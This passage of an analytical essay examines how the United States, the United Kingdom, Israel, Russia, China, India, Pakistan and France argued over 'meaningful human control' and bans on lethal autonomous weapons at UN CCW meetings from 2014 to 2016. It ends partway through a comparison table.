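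Arkin had called the human "the weakest point in the kill chain" and argued that robots might behave more ethically than soldiers. But he supported a moratorium until governments had agreed on definitions and found out whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. Wareham's notes do not show the United States taking up that part of his argument.

In 2015 the US delegation argued that weapons had become more precise and in many ways less likely to cause collateral damage, and that LAWS "may continue this trend". It suggested that LAWS might also make governments more willing to join peacekeeping operations or to stop gross human rights violations when they would otherwise hesitate to send troops. Japan had feared the same effect in 2014, when it warned that fully autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for using force. Whether a lower threshold would do good or harm depends on which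 wars governments would then choose to fight. The United States responded to objections based on dignity by saying that armed conflict does violence to human dignity whatever the weapon.

The history supports only part of the prediction. A precise weapon lands close to the object someone has aimed it at, but an autonomous weapon also has to choose the object, and precision does not help if it chooses the wrong one, such as an airport radar. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who debated Arkin in 2014, said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet have a reliable way to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that there was no quantitative way to weigh military advantage against civilian lives. The American case is much stronger for shooting down incoming missiles, which requires speed more than an understanding of people.

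Even if the argument succeeds, it is a stronger objection to a ban than to a duty of human control. Any lives the weapons could save would be lost under a ban, but under a duty of control they would be lost only where human involvement made the weapons slower or less accurate. That may happen in missile defence, but it need not happen when there is time to look at a target.

### Best practices for weapons reviews

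The United States thought that people should exercise judgment long before an attack, so it wanted the CCW to work on the decision whether to acquire a weapon. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, which requires weapons reviews, but its own policy had long required them.

The proposal became more specific over time. In October 2014 the United States told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that further talks could cover "the comprehensive review of weapon systems", according to Scoop's *69th UNGA First Committee Discussion on Conventional Weapons*. The following month Meier (2014), in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, suggested a set of best practices that states might agree by consensus in time for the CCW's 2016 review conference. In April 2016 Meier asked that conference to begin work on a legally non-binding document describing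 a full review process, including legal, policy, technical and operational practices. Two days later the delegation stressed that reviewers of weapons with autonomous functions must ensure they are predictable and reliable enough.

Meier called the document "an interim step" and insisted that it would not endorse LAWS. It would help any state considering a new weapon and make reviews more consistent. The proposal went further than Germany's idea of publishing national procedures because it would give governments a common description of a good review to measure their own against, though each would still reach its own conclusions.

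The proposal relied on the United States' view that a weapon is lawful unless a rule prohibits it, and that IHL contained no specific rule against autonomy. In 2014 the United States said that the Martens Clause did not prohibit any weapon and only restated that customary principles apply where no specific law exists. It rejected the idea that public opinion could make a weapon unlawful, since "new weapons are often publicly denounced" and the law would have to change whenever the public mood did. In 2015 it was somewhat more accommodating, saying that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience were relevant to the moral debate and might in time point to emerging norms. But it cautioned delegates against confusing what was "morally undesirable" with what the law already prohibited.

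If that view is correct, a thorough review can identify an indiscriminate or unreliable munition, but reviewers cannot reject a munition merely because no human approves its targets. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC also warned in 2015 that states relying on national reviews might apply IHL inconsistently. Best practices could reduce this inconsistency but not supply the missing rule on how much a human must know about each attack, and the United States did not propose using them for that purpose.

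The Department of Defense revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 but kept its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In September 2026 the United States did not block the report that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus.

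## The United Kingdom and Israel: existing law and built-in human judgment

Like the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel preferred to talk about human judgment, and neither saw a need for new law on LAWS. The UK told the Geneva meetings that fully autonomous weapons might never exist and promised not to develop them. In 2016, however, it defined them as machines that could understand what a commander wanted and why. Israel made no such promise, and argued that LAWS would only do what people had designed them to do and might bring military and humanitarian benefits.

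### The United Kingdom's promise of human control

The campaign's report on the May 2014 meeting lists the UK among the states that stressed human control. That does not show that the delegation used the word "meaningful". The listing is also compatible with the UK's later resistance, since the UK had committed itself to human control as a national policy without accepting that states needed a shared test of how much control is enough, or a treaty containing one.

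At first the UK was open to the phrase "meaningful human control". Around the end of 2014, Lord Astor of Hever told the House of Lords on the government's behalf that it was "an emergent concept" that the UK was "working to define with interested parties", according to Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*. He said that in UK operations a human assessed every target and authorised every weapon release. A human also found the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, a naval gun system that automatically tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft. Even with those systems, he said, a human had to authorise the release.

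In April 2015 the UK described such weapons less strictly. It said that a few defensive systems could operate in automatic mode, but that there was "always a person involved in setting the parameters". That person sets the parameters before any incoming missile appears, whereas authorising a release sounds like approving a shot. The two statements agree only if switching a system to automatic mode counts as authorising everything it then fires at, which would mean that one human decision could cover many shots.

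By May 2016 the government no longer said it was working to define the phrase. Tobias Ellwood, a Foreign Office minister, wrote to campaigners that it was "not a concept that we currently use in our policy or doctrine". He explained in the letter, reproduced in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016), that what counts as meaningful is "an almost entirely subjective judgment" and that any system built on the phrase would be open to many interpretations.

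States had not agreed on what "meaningful human control" meant, but the law on which the UK relied also contains terms that require judgment, such as "excessive" civilian harm. Armed forces can apply that rule because manuals, training and legal advice have made it more specific. States could have done the same for "meaningful", and the UK had said in 2014 that it was trying to do so.

Ellwood preferred the term "intelligent partnership" for the relationship between an operator and a partly autonomous weapon. The delegation had used it in Geneva to describe autonomous systems assisting humans. The term does not specify what the human partner must know or be able to stop. Dan Saxon, an invited speaker who wanted to prioritize human-machine teamwork, asked the 2016 meeting how far the technology could go before such teamwork "effectively becomes meaningless".

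### Ten questions about a target

On 14 April 2015, the UK gave its fullest explanation of what it meant by human judgment, listing ten "target validation" questions. It called them "part of an iterative process carried out by targeting staff" and said there could be others. In an iterative process, staff return to earlier questions as information changes. For example, if an enemy radar moves next to a clinic, they have to reconsider an attack that looked lawful an hour before. Wareham gives the number of questions but not their wording.

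The UK argued that a robot able to answer these questions would need programming "beyond current technology and beyond even that envisaged for the future". It concluded that the process was "fundamentally based upon human judgment".

The list is good evidence of how British staff plan an attack on a target they have already identified. Merel Ekelhof, an invited speaker in 2016, made the related point that weapons operate within a targeting process that contributes a great deal to human decisions. But the list shows much less about a weapon that searches for its own target. Before launching a radar-hunting munition, staff can ask about the type of radar, the area and the civilians likely to be there, but not about the particular radar the munition will find an hour later.

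British members of the campaign raised this problem in a letter to the Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, on 6 April 2016. They appreciated the presentation on targeting but asked how the UK would keep a weapon under human control after releasing it.

The UK's argument also depended partly on a forecast that software would remain unable to answer the ten questions. If software became able to answer them, the UK would have to say whether humans should still do so. Wareham records the UK saying that machines could not make these judgments, but not that the law reserves them for humans.

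### The "higher level intent" definition

On 12 April 2016 the UK gave the third meeting a three-page working definition. According to Wareham, a fully autonomous lethal weapon system would have three abilities:

- It could understand, interpret and apply "higher level intent and direction", because it would know precisely what a commander intended to do "and perhaps more importantly why".
- It would have a "sophisticated perception of its environment" and of the context in which it was operating.
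- It would decide to take or abort actions to bring about a desired result without human oversight, although a human might still be present.

The UK added that the outcome could be unpredictable.

Suppose a commander wants to disable enemy radars so that aircraft can evacuate civilians. A machine that met the UK's definition would understand this purpose. If the aircraft changed their route, it might leave a radar alone because destroying it would no longer help the evacuation. An ordinary radar-hunting munition has no information about the evacuation and would attack the radar anyway. The munition would be a LAWS under Cuba's definition, because it selects and attacks a target without further human intervention, but not under the UK's.

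The British threshold therefore excludes the weapons that most need human control, those that only match signals. They depend entirely on the limits people set for them, whereas a weapon that understood why it was fighting would have some basis for holding its fire.

The definition also weakened the UK's promise. In April 2015 the UK had said that it "does not possess fully autonomous weapons systems and has no intention of developing them". Under the 2016 definition, this promise covered only machines that the UK itself thought might never exist. The UK could have kept the promise and still developed an aircraft that found and attacked targets unaided, as long as the aircraft did not understand its commander's purpose. In May 2016 Ellwood ruled out only lethal weapons that could operate "without any human control", which does not exclude weapons under slight control.

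The UK had also made a much broader promise that its weapons would always be under human control, whether or not they counted as LAWS. But it had not explained what it meant by control, and this was a large part of Article 36's criticism. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (April 2016) called the British concept of LAWS "narrow and futuristic" and argued that the concept appeared to permit weapons that could operate without the necessary human control.

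Article 36's example was Taranis, an experimental stealth aircraft that the Ministry of Defence and BAE Systems were investing in. Its trials included autonomous functions for locating and engaging targets. Testing these functions did not break either promise, because the UK could still require a person to approve each attack. But the UK's definition of LAWS would not have required this approval, and Article 36 wanted a policy requiring it.

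#### Why the UK left out existing weapons

In 2016 the UK wanted the talks to exclude highly automated weapons that armed forces already had. It had taken the same position at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014). The exclusion followed from the definition, because a system such as Phalanx works within parameters that a person has set and does not interpret anyone's intentions.

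The UK also had a practical reason to oppose a ban, since a broad one might have deprived it of weapons that protect its ships from missiles. Ellwood wrote that delegations disagreed about whether a prohibition would include existing systems.

Laura Boillot of Article 36 thought studying how people control existing weapons would help states decide what was acceptable in future ones. States could, for example, have examined Phalanx as a possible case of adequate control and still exempted it from any prohibition. By keeping such systems out of the talks, the UK protected them but made its own idea of human control harder to examine.

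#### How the UK later changed its definition

The United Kingdom kept its definition after the informal meetings. The definition appears in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a Foreign and Commonwealth Office letter of December 2017, and in military doctrine published that year. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations and belongs to the campaign, the doctrine acknowledged that other countries and industry used different definitions. A parliamentary committee concluded that the British definition hampered attempts to reach international agreement, and gave the government until December 2018 to revise it.

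Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) argued that the UK had been unable to contribute substantively to the international debate because its definition was so far from current technology. Moyes (2020) was more favourable in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, finding useful detail on human control scattered through the UK's statements, but thought the UK had obscured this detail by insisting that existing law was sufficient.

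The government has since dropped the wording about intent. UNA-UK reports that it now considers weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This makes the promise much more useful, because it concerns what people do rather than how sophisticated the machine is. But "context-appropriate" needs as much interpretation as "meaningful", which the UK had rejected as subjective.

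### Why the UK saw no need for new rules

In the legal session of April 2015, the UK called IHL the applicable framework for assessing and using all weapons in armed conflict. It saw "no reason to believe" that IHL would be unable to deal with "an evolution in automation". Two days later it said it was "not convinced" of the value of additional guidelines or legislation.

The UK's doubt about guidelines set it apart from the United States, which was proposing a non-binding document on best practices. The UK did propose transparency about states' military doctrine, their weapons reviews and how they develop these weapons. It also supported another informal meeting, but did not say whether it wanted a Group of Governmental Experts.

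A year later the UK told delegates that a pre-emptive ban was unnecessary as long as states made sure that weapons "can be used lawfully before being sanctioned for use". It said that responsibility lay with the human operator and "flows up the chain of command". Ellwood's letter of May 2016 gave three reasons for not supporting a new treaty.

The first argument was that IHL was sufficient and that a treaty might undermine it by giving the impression that it wasn't. Ellwood wanted the CCW to focus on getting states to comply with existing law. Better compliance would help, but it doesn't conflict with adopting a specific rule. The CCW's own protocols add rules on particular weapons, and the general law continues to apply alongside them.

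Ellwood also wrote that more autonomous technology could make weapons more precise and improve disaster relief and logistics. This is a reasonable objection to a broad ban, but it has little force against a ban on LAWS as the UK defined them. Relief and logistics systems are not weapons, and a missile can be precise without understanding a commander's intentions.

Ellwood's last reason was that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". Since the UK had just given its own definition, he presumably meant that states had not agreed on one. Gro Nystuen, an invited speaker, had told the 2016 meeting that treaties do not exhaustively define every category of weapon they regulate. The UK itself later became more wary, and its *Characterization of LAWS* warns that definitions can have "unintended consequences" and draw arbitrary lines.

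If LAWS might never exist and the UK would never build them, a ban on LAWS as the UK defined them would have restricted it very little. Its opposition makes more sense if it expected a treaty to set a lower threshold and cover weapons the UK owned or might want. Ellwood's remark about existing systems supports this explanation, though it is not presented as the main reason in the letter.

In April 2016 Article 36 wrote that the UK appeared to be the only state to have explicitly ruled out new international law. It also noted that the UK had taken a similar position early in the negotiations on incendiary weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. "Ruled out" is slightly too strong, since Ellwood wrote in a letter a month later that the UK did not support the need for a treaty "now".

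### Israel: weapons that carry out human decisions

In the opening debate of the April 2015 meeting, Israel asked states to keep "an open mind" about the "possible positive capabilities" of future systems. It expected these systems to take many forms and operate in many environments. It said they "must comply" with the existing laws of war and that their "prudent employment" might promote compliance. According to Wareham, Israel was the only state to suggest benefits in that debate, though the United States did so later in the week.

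Two days later Israel referred to "various phrases" about "the appropriate degree of human involvement", including "meaningful human control", but did not adopt that term. Israel considered it "safe to assume" that human judgment would be part of any process to introduce LAWS. People would exercise it in research, development, programming, testing, review and approval, and in the decision to use the weapon. Israel concluded that "LAWS will not actually be making decisions or exercising judgment by themselves", but would operate as humans had designed and programmed them. It said those humans were responsible for making sure the weapons complied with IHL.

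These stages are almost the same as the American ones, but Israel assumed that human judgment would be present in every case, which gave states no way to identify a weapon with too little of it. The US directive required appropriate levels of human judgment, so a weapon could fail to meet the requirement.

The assumption is most plausible for a state with a professional army and a thorough process for acquiring weapons. Iraq told the same meeting that Islamic State forces had obtained armed drones on the black market, and asked how governments could keep LAWS away from terrorists. A group that bought such a weapon would have taken no part in designing, testing or reviewing it.

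#### If the machine does not decide, who does?

The United States had made a similar claim in 2014. The claim raises a difficulty even for a munition that only compares signals with a list. If the munition makes no decision and the commander has not chosen the radar it attacks, nobody has decided to attack that particular radar.

Israel could reply that the commander decided to attack whichever radar the munition found. That may be enough if the commander knows what is in the area, but otherwise the decision covers targets that nobody has considered.

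The claim is also harder to defend for more capable machines. Eliav Lieblich, an academic who addressed the 2016 meeting, said autonomous weapons need to "exercise discretion". A weapon that has to exercise discretion in unfamiliar surroundings does more than follow a list, even if people wrote all its software.

#### What an Israeli weapons review examined

In *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Yaron, 2016), an Israeli diplomat described on 13 April 2016 how the army reviews new weapons. According to the statement, a military lawyer asks much the same three questions as an American reviewer: whether soldiers can use the weapon discriminately, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether customary law or a treaty binding Israel prohibits or restricts weapons of its kind.

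The lawyer considers the weapon's planned uses and the normal circumstances in which it would be used, but need not foresee unusual uses or misuse. The review takes place before a project is formally approved, and lawyers often advise earlier. They can approve a weapon subject to restrictions, which the army must include in its operational directives.

Such restrictions could provide much of the control that Article 36 wanted. But as in the American process, none of the three questions is about how much control a human must have, so another state's lawyer could approve the same weapon without restrictions.

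Excluding unusual circumstances also matters more for autonomous weapons than for rifles, because a rifle works much the same way everywhere, while an autonomous weapon may respond badly to surroundings its designers did not expect. Yaron relied on testing to reduce this risk, and presumed that states able to develop LAWS would have the resources to ensure they were predictable.

Yaron repeated Israel's 2015 statement about human judgment almost word for word, but omitted the sentence saying that LAWS would not make decisions. Nothing suggests that Israel had withdrawn that claim. The statement added that if the use of LAWS broke the law, Israel would expect individuals to be held to account.

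Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not oblige it to carry out weapons reviews. Yaron nevertheless called them the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, and hoped that the CCW would identify best practices "sufficiently flexible" to suit different national procedures. On this point Israel was closer to the United States than to the UK.

#### Existing weapons and the step-by-step approach

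Israel, like the UK, said that LAWS did not yet exist. Critics pointed to weapons already in service, and Acheson cited Israel's Harpy drone, which automatically detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters, much like the munition in the example above. Wareham records no Israeli definition of LAWS at the 2015 or 2016 meeting, so it is unclear why Israel would have excluded the Harpy.

In November 2014 a Palestinian representative, Adel Atieh, alleged that observation towers around Gaza had automatic guns "with lethal autonomous capabilities" and that these had killed several farmers. The Israeli army did not respond to the Arms Control Association's request for comment. Atieh's statement, as the association reports it, does not make clear whether an operator had to approve each shot. If one did, the guns would not have been autonomous under Cuba's definition. The Harpy is therefore better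 evidence that weapons with autonomy in their critical functions already existed.

On 11 April 2016 Israel said it did not support a pre-emptive ban and proposed a "step-by-step approach". It repeated that LAWS might have military and humanitarian benefits. Wareham does not record what the steps would be, but the best practices that Yaron proposed two days later could have been one of them.

Israel wanted this work to stay in the CCW. In December 2016, Yaron called the CCW "the only forum which includes all the most relevant actors" and praised its balance between military and humanitarian considerations (*5th Review Conference CCW*, 2016). The CCW's consensus rule also let Israel block any step it considered premature.

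### Objections to the phrase and to a legal duty

The UK objected to both the phrase and a treaty based on it, but its opposition to a treaty was more consistent. Article 36's *UK urged to show leadership on defining global standard for control* reports that in late 2017 the government told campaigners its "consistent view" had been that the Group of Governmental Experts should work on definitions of LAWS and meaningful human control. Yet in 2016 Ellwood had written that the phrase's ambiguity would not help in framing future discussions. The UK was evidently willing to discuss the phrase, but it did not accept it as the basis of a new legal duty.

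Israel objected more mildly to the phrase "meaningful human control". In Wareham's notes, it mentions the phrase as one of several possibilities, without criticising it directly, and then speaks of human judgment. Israel explicitly opposed a ban. It did not separately reject a positive duty of control in these statements, but its preference for flexible recommendations was hard to reconcile with such a duty.

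The two governments also described LAWS in incompatible ways. The UK defined a LAWS as a weapon that decides what to do without human oversight, while Israel said that LAWS would not make decisions at all. Both descriptions supported the view that states did not need a ban. The UK thought such machines too remote and ill-defined to prohibit, and Israel thought that people would already have exercised the necessary judgment.

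In submissions to the UN in 2024, both governments kept the main parts of these positions. The United Kingdom said that IHL and existing regulation were the suitable framework and that human judgment would always be necessary in developing and using autonomous weapons. Israel said that such weapons could serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations. Neither government blocked the report that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus in September 2026.

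## Russia, China, India, Pakistan and France: different doubts about a vague term

Other states besides the United Kingdom and the United States found "meaningful human control" unclear. France called the notion "too vague", India and Pakistan also used the word "vague", and Russia asked what the phrase meant. China denied that everyone supported it. The five governments had different worries. Russia did not want states to add political criteria to IHL. China thought that supporters of the phrase were mistaking silence for agreement. India feared that the talks might legitimise the weapons and widen the technology gap between states. Pakistan wanted a ban and would not accept the phrase as a substitute. France wanted a more specific term.

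### Russia: human control without a new standard

In May 2014 Russia mostly asked other governments to slow down. On the first day it said that they were "only at the very beginning of the path" and lacked definitions of "automated" and "autonomous". It was sure only that the talks concerned future weapons and a "new type of war". It said the aim should be to identify future work and "not prejudge" it. On the last day Russia said that states were in unexplored territory, had no need to hurry, and should keep any further work in the existing format.

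Russia said little about meaningful human control that year, and Wareham named only India and the United States as hesitant about it. In the legal session, however, Russia said that IHL was law for human beings, and thought this made IHL more important when a weapon had autonomy. Brazil later drew almost the opposite conclusion, doubting that a protocol about human actions was relevant to machines.

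Russia went much further in April 2015. In the legal session it described how the defence ministry, legal specialists and "grassroots individuals" were contributing to its national policy. It then said the human factor in decisions to use automated and autonomous weapons should "not only be kept but also increased" as autonomy grows. The next day it spoke of the "unacceptability of losing control" over such weapons, something it had never affirmed before, according to Wareham. In the closing exchange it noted "widespread interest" in keeping humans involved. But it still had questions about the word "meaningful" and promised to do "serious homework" on it.

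Russia could say all this and still resist the phrase, because losing control of a weapon is different from lacking control over an attack. A commander loses control of a weapon when it does something its users did not intend, for instance because it malfunctions or an enemy hacks it. Every army wants to avoid that. Article 36 was also worried about weapons that work as intended. If a radar-hunting munition finds a radar beside a clinic and destroys the radar as programmed, its users have not lost control of it in this narrow sense, but nobody has judged that particular attack. Russia did not explain which sense it meant and committed itself only to the narrow one.

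The remark about the human factor seems more demanding, but it is also ambiguous, because Russia did not say at what stage the human role should grow. A more autonomous weapon usually needs less human involvement during an attack, so requiring more involvement at that stage would leave little benefit from the autonomy. If the role can grow in design, testing or planning instead, Russia's principle resembles the American and Israeli accounts of human judgment, and a weapon could satisfy it without anyone approving its targets.

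Russia also had a legal reason for caution. It asked whether states could develop criteria for a weapon's military or technical parameters that would keep it in line with IHL. But it warned that judging the weapons good or bad would open a "Pandora's box" of "political bias" and create "different criteria outside of IHL". "Meaningful" could easily become such a criterion, since one government might call another's control inadequate without showing that the weapon broke any existing rule. Russia saw the duty to obey IHL as the only element common to all the opinions it had heard that week. On this view, human control matters because it helps armed forces obey the law, and a separate duty of control is unnecessary.

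Russia's view of the Martens Clause complicates this position. Russia accepted the clause as "an integral part of customary international law", and campaigners used the same clause to argue for human control. According to Wareham's notes, Russia also called the clause "a very significant barrier" to *limiting* the development of LAWS. It probably meant a barrier to developing them, because a clause that protects people would hardly stand in the way of limits.

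Despite the homework promised a year earlier, Russia had given no public answer by April 2016. It was still asking what meaningful human control meant, and it offered no definition of LAWS. Wareham complained that Russia, like China but to a lesser extent, spent much of the meeting reacting to other states without explaining its own position. No state spoke against a Group of Governmental Experts in the opening debate, but on the last afternoon Russia called more formal discussions "premature" because delegations held "divergent and conflicting positions" on what they were discussing.

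But an expert group was the obvious place to work out a common understanding. If states must agree on the subject before formal talks begin, a government that offers no definition can postpone those talks indefinitely. Russia may still have been sincere, since it had warned against haste from the start, when few governments had a policy. Its 2015 remarks on transparency suggest that it also had other motives. It called that topic "premature because the subject is not fully defined", but it also raised an objection that an agreed definition would not have resolved. It doubted that countries developing the technology would be open about it, given their commercial interests and the competitive advantage at stake.

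### China: silence and "certain evil weapons"

China did not speak in the opening debate of 2014. The next day it objected to an NGO's description of it as "hesitant" about the CCW mandate, and said it had "vigorously contributed" to the decision. At the end of the meeting it said states would find it difficult to review such weapons without knowing what they wanted to evaluate.

China's main point about meaningful human control, made on 14 April 2015, was that the support for it did not show that states that had not spoken were also in favour. On the last day of the meeting, China added that few developing countries were in the room, so it was hard to know what the majority thought.

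China objected to a claim about support for the phrase, not to its meaning. The objection was fair, because a state's silence at an informal meeting does not show that it supports the phrase. Silence lets a decision pass when a CCW chair proposes one, but nobody puts the phrase to a decision at an informal meeting. However, the objection gave China no reason to reject meaningful human control, and Wareham does not record China saying whether it did.

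China showed more interest in a ban. In 2015 it called the "prospect of cold-blooded killing" by autonomous weapons "worrisome" and thought it "better to take precautionary measures than deal with the aftermath". It challenged the lawyers who opposed a ban to say what its disadvantages would be. It also asked why states had adopted the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if they already had a duty to review new weapons. That duty dates from 1977, before either treaty, so governments evidently did not think national reviews made treaties on particular weapons unnecessary.

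China disagreed with Russia about existing law. It called LAWS "an entirely new phenomenon" and said that states could not assume that IHL applied to them automatically, because that assumption might legitimise the weapons. It also feared for the strategic balance, since developing countries did not have such weapons and would become their victims.

On 12 April 2016 China declined to define LAWS and asked instead whether states could find "something that is agreeable to all" on the weapons' functions, characteristics, effectiveness, targets and scenarios of use. Two days later it repeated a proposal from the previous year "to preemptively ban certain evil weapons". It did not say which weapons it meant, and the campaign did not add China to the list of states calling for a ban.

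A ban needs a definition at least as much as a duty of control does, because states have to know what they may not build. By supporting a ban in principle without defining what it would cover, China could appear close to the campaign's position without restricting its own programmes. Later accounts give some reason to doubt China's commitment. The Quint, an Indian news site, reports that China called for a ban only on using the weapons, not on developing or producing them. The China analyst Elsa Kania, quoted in Seminar's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, thought that even this apparent commitment was unlikely to stop China from building autonomous weapons.

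### India: which human task, and who benefits?

At the end of the 2014 meeting, India said that the "vague concept" of human control needed more discussion. In April 2015 it said "our doubts have deepened", because meaningful human control was not a stand-alone idea and its meaning, purpose and implications were unclear.

These sharper remarks come from the campaign's notes, but India's own text from 17 April 2015 confirms their substance in milder language. In *Statement by PR to CD at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, India's ambassador, Varma (2015), reported "wide divergences" on meaningful human control. Varma said it was unclear whether states could distinguish between "oversight, review, control or judgement", or how these would apply to a weapon from its conception and design to its production, deployment and use.

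This objection concerns more than the word "meaningful". Oversight could mean watching a weapon operate, and review could mean checking its design. Control affects what the weapon does, while judgement concerns whether an attack is justified. A treaty could require any of these at any stage, and the phrase "meaningful human control" does not specify which one or when.

The original phrase gave part of an answer, because "over individual attacks" ties the duty to the use of the weapon. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, acknowledged that different actors had used the phrase in different ways. Delegations rarely repeated "over individual attacks", so the debate lost some of the precision that India wanted.

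India was also concerned about which states would gain from new weapons and new rules. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2014, Varma (2014), in *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma Permanent Representative of India*, asked states to consider how the spread of LAWS would affect international security, as well as whether the weapons were legal. Varma wanted stronger controls on armed conflict that did not "widen the technology gap amongst states" or encourage a government to use force because it expected fewer casualties of its own. Varma (2015), in *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma, Permanent Representative of India*, repeated these conditions a year later.

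A duty of human control could itself widen the gap, although India did not say this explicitly. Suppose a treaty allowed autonomous weapons only if the commander had up-to-date information about the target area and a secure link to the weapon. A state with satellites and protected communications could meet that standard, but a poorer state might not, and would then have to give up weapons that richer states could lawfully keep.

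India first raised its fear of legitimising the weapons in another context, when it warned in 2015 against talking only about transparency. The Quint describes a later version of the argument, in which India did not want the issue of human control to legitimise the spread of LAWS. Article 36 (2015) had already tried to rule out that reading, telling the second meeting that it "certainly" did not see meaningful human control as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons. But any test that excludes some weapons can let others through. A clearer phrase would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because a state whose weapon met an exact standard could claim international approval for it.

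In April 2016 India refused to define LAWS and called the proposed definitions "self-serving" attempts to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. It proposed that states first define the "scope of discussion". It also asked the governments that relied on weapons reviews how many times they had rejected a weapon.

These doubts did not mean that India opposed human control. In a later working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, India held that ultimate responsibility for the use of LAWS would always rest with the human operator or user. This position assigns responsibility for an attack but does not specify how much the person must know or be able to stop.

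### Pakistan: no substitute for a ban

Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on LAWS, and its doubts about the phrase followed from that position. On the last day of the 2014 meeting, it said the "vague" notion of meaningful human control would not satisfy it as an alternative to a ban. It wanted "clear and common rules with no uncertainty". A year later, Pakistan said it was "equally confused" by the concept and asked whether a machine should have the power to take human life at all.

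Much of Pakistan's case against autonomous weapons would have remained even if states had agreed on a strict standard of human control. Pakistan feared "one-sided killing", in which a state with autonomous weapons attacks without risking its own soldiers and so goes to war more easily. A commander's close control over every attack would protect civilians better, but it would not remove this imbalance. Pakistan also warned that countermeasures could include nuclear weapons, and asked whether possessing autonomous weapons would justify keeping nuclear capabilities.

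In 2015 Pakistan also asked whether it was not counter-intuitive for humans to keep making decisions based on a machine as machines gained more autonomy over critical decisions. Wareham's summary is brief, but the worry seems to be that someone who depends on a machine's analysis has little basis for disagreeing with it. In that case, requiring a human decision might change very little.

By April 2016 Pakistan was somewhat less dismissive of "meaningful human control". It said that the term had "gained some traction" and offered an approach to the subject, but did not meet the technological, legal and moral requirements. Unlike Russia, China and India, it also proposed its own working terms, describing autonomy as the "ability to select targets". Before the CCW's review conference that December, Pakistan again called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons and asked states developing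 them to place an immediate moratorium on their production.

### France: autonomy and predictability instead

Wareham's overview of the 2014 meeting lists France among the states that stressed meaningful human control, but in the session notes France refers only to "permanent human control". France wanted humans to remain the sole point of decision, and thought it premature to take a definitive stand while the advantages and disadvantages of the weapons were unclear.

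In April 2015 France noted how often delegates had referred to meaningful human control, but it considered the notion "too vague". It found that "autonomy seems more specific", and suggested predictability as "an interesting path for us to go down". France nevertheless had no plans for autonomous weapons that open fire, and relied entirely on humans for decisions to fire.

Predictability has the advantage that testers can measure it. They could expose a radar-hunting munition to thousands of military and civilian signals and count its mistakes. But states would still have to agree on how many mistakes were acceptable, which is no easier than deciding how much control is meaningful. A predictable weapon can also be wrong. For example, a munition might reliably attack every enemy radar, including one beside a clinic. France itself had asked in 2014 what "predictable" meant. Moyes counted predictable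 technology as one element of control, so France was proposing to replace the campaigners' concept with one part of it.

Autonomy remained a vague term until France defined it more narrowly. In 2014 France thought it premature to write a definition, but by 2016 it described LAWS as weapons that would move without human help, adapt to an unpredictable environment, and select and engage targets. According to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, an article on the Geneva debates, the French definition also required the weapon to have no communication or control link with the chain of command. A French paper quoted by PAX likewise excludes remotely operated and supervised weapons.

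France's definition of LAWS is precise, but it excludes a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets and reports back to headquarters. France's practice of leaving decisions to fire to humans would have kept its own forces from using such a weapon, but an agreement limited to LAWS as France defined them would not have stopped anyone else from using one.

In April 2016 France called a preventive ban on LAWS premature. It said it could not consider developing or using the weapons "unless they could respect IHL in complex environment", which left open the possibility that it would change its position if the technology improved.

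### Was the phrase too vague to use?

The phrase "meaningful human control" was vague, but it excluded at least two cases. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the third meeting, derived the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second, taken from Article 36, is that an operator who merely presses a button when prompted does not exercise meaningful control. France and Russia had said things close to the first premise, but neither is on record as addressing the second, which explains why the control has to be "meaningful".

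Supporters could also reply, as a Human Rights Watch speaker did, that states usually settle definitions last. Gro Nystuen made the same point at the 2016 meeting, calling definitions "more about process than substantive elements". *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* objects that LAWS are different because states have no shared experience of them. The objection has some force against defining LAWS late, but much less against defining control late. Armed forces had decades of experience in controlling missiles, mines and air defences, and could have compared what they required of commanders. If anything, this favours starting from control rather than from autonomy, the starting point France preferred.

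Nystuen's point responds to Russia's refusal to begin formal talks until the words were clear, but not to Pakistan's fear that they would still be unclear when the talks ended. Deciding by consensus makes that outcome more likely, because governments that disagree can often agree on a sentence that each interprets differently.

The reply that "appropriate" is no clearer than "meaningful" works against the United States, but not against these five governments, because none of them was proposing the American wording. It also does not make "meaningful" any more precise.

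Article 36's *Evaluating human control* (2013) was more constructive. It conceded that any adjective would leave open "what the parameters of that control must be", and proposed to set these out as guidance for weapons reviews, alongside the legal duty and the prohibition that Article 36 wanted. The guidance would have answered many of France and India's questions about the term's meaning, and states could have updated it as technology changed. Pakistan would have been harder to satisfy, since it dismissed weapons reviews as a "purely national exercise". Russia could still have said that the new duty lay outside existing IHL.

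### Would a clearer term have won them over?

Morley, an outside observer of the second meeting, found widespread agreement that controlling autonomous weapons was important, but no consensus on how to do it. A year later, Acheson reported that most speakers in the opening debate wanted humans to remain responsible for the use of force, while a handful argued against a new multilateral instrument. The five governments' views on what the talks should produce depended little on the wording of "meaningful human control".

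| State | Position on a ban, 2014–2016 | Position on a formal expert group, April 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Did not call for one | Did not say |
| China | Proposed banning "certain evil weapons" | Did not say, but wanted more representative talks |
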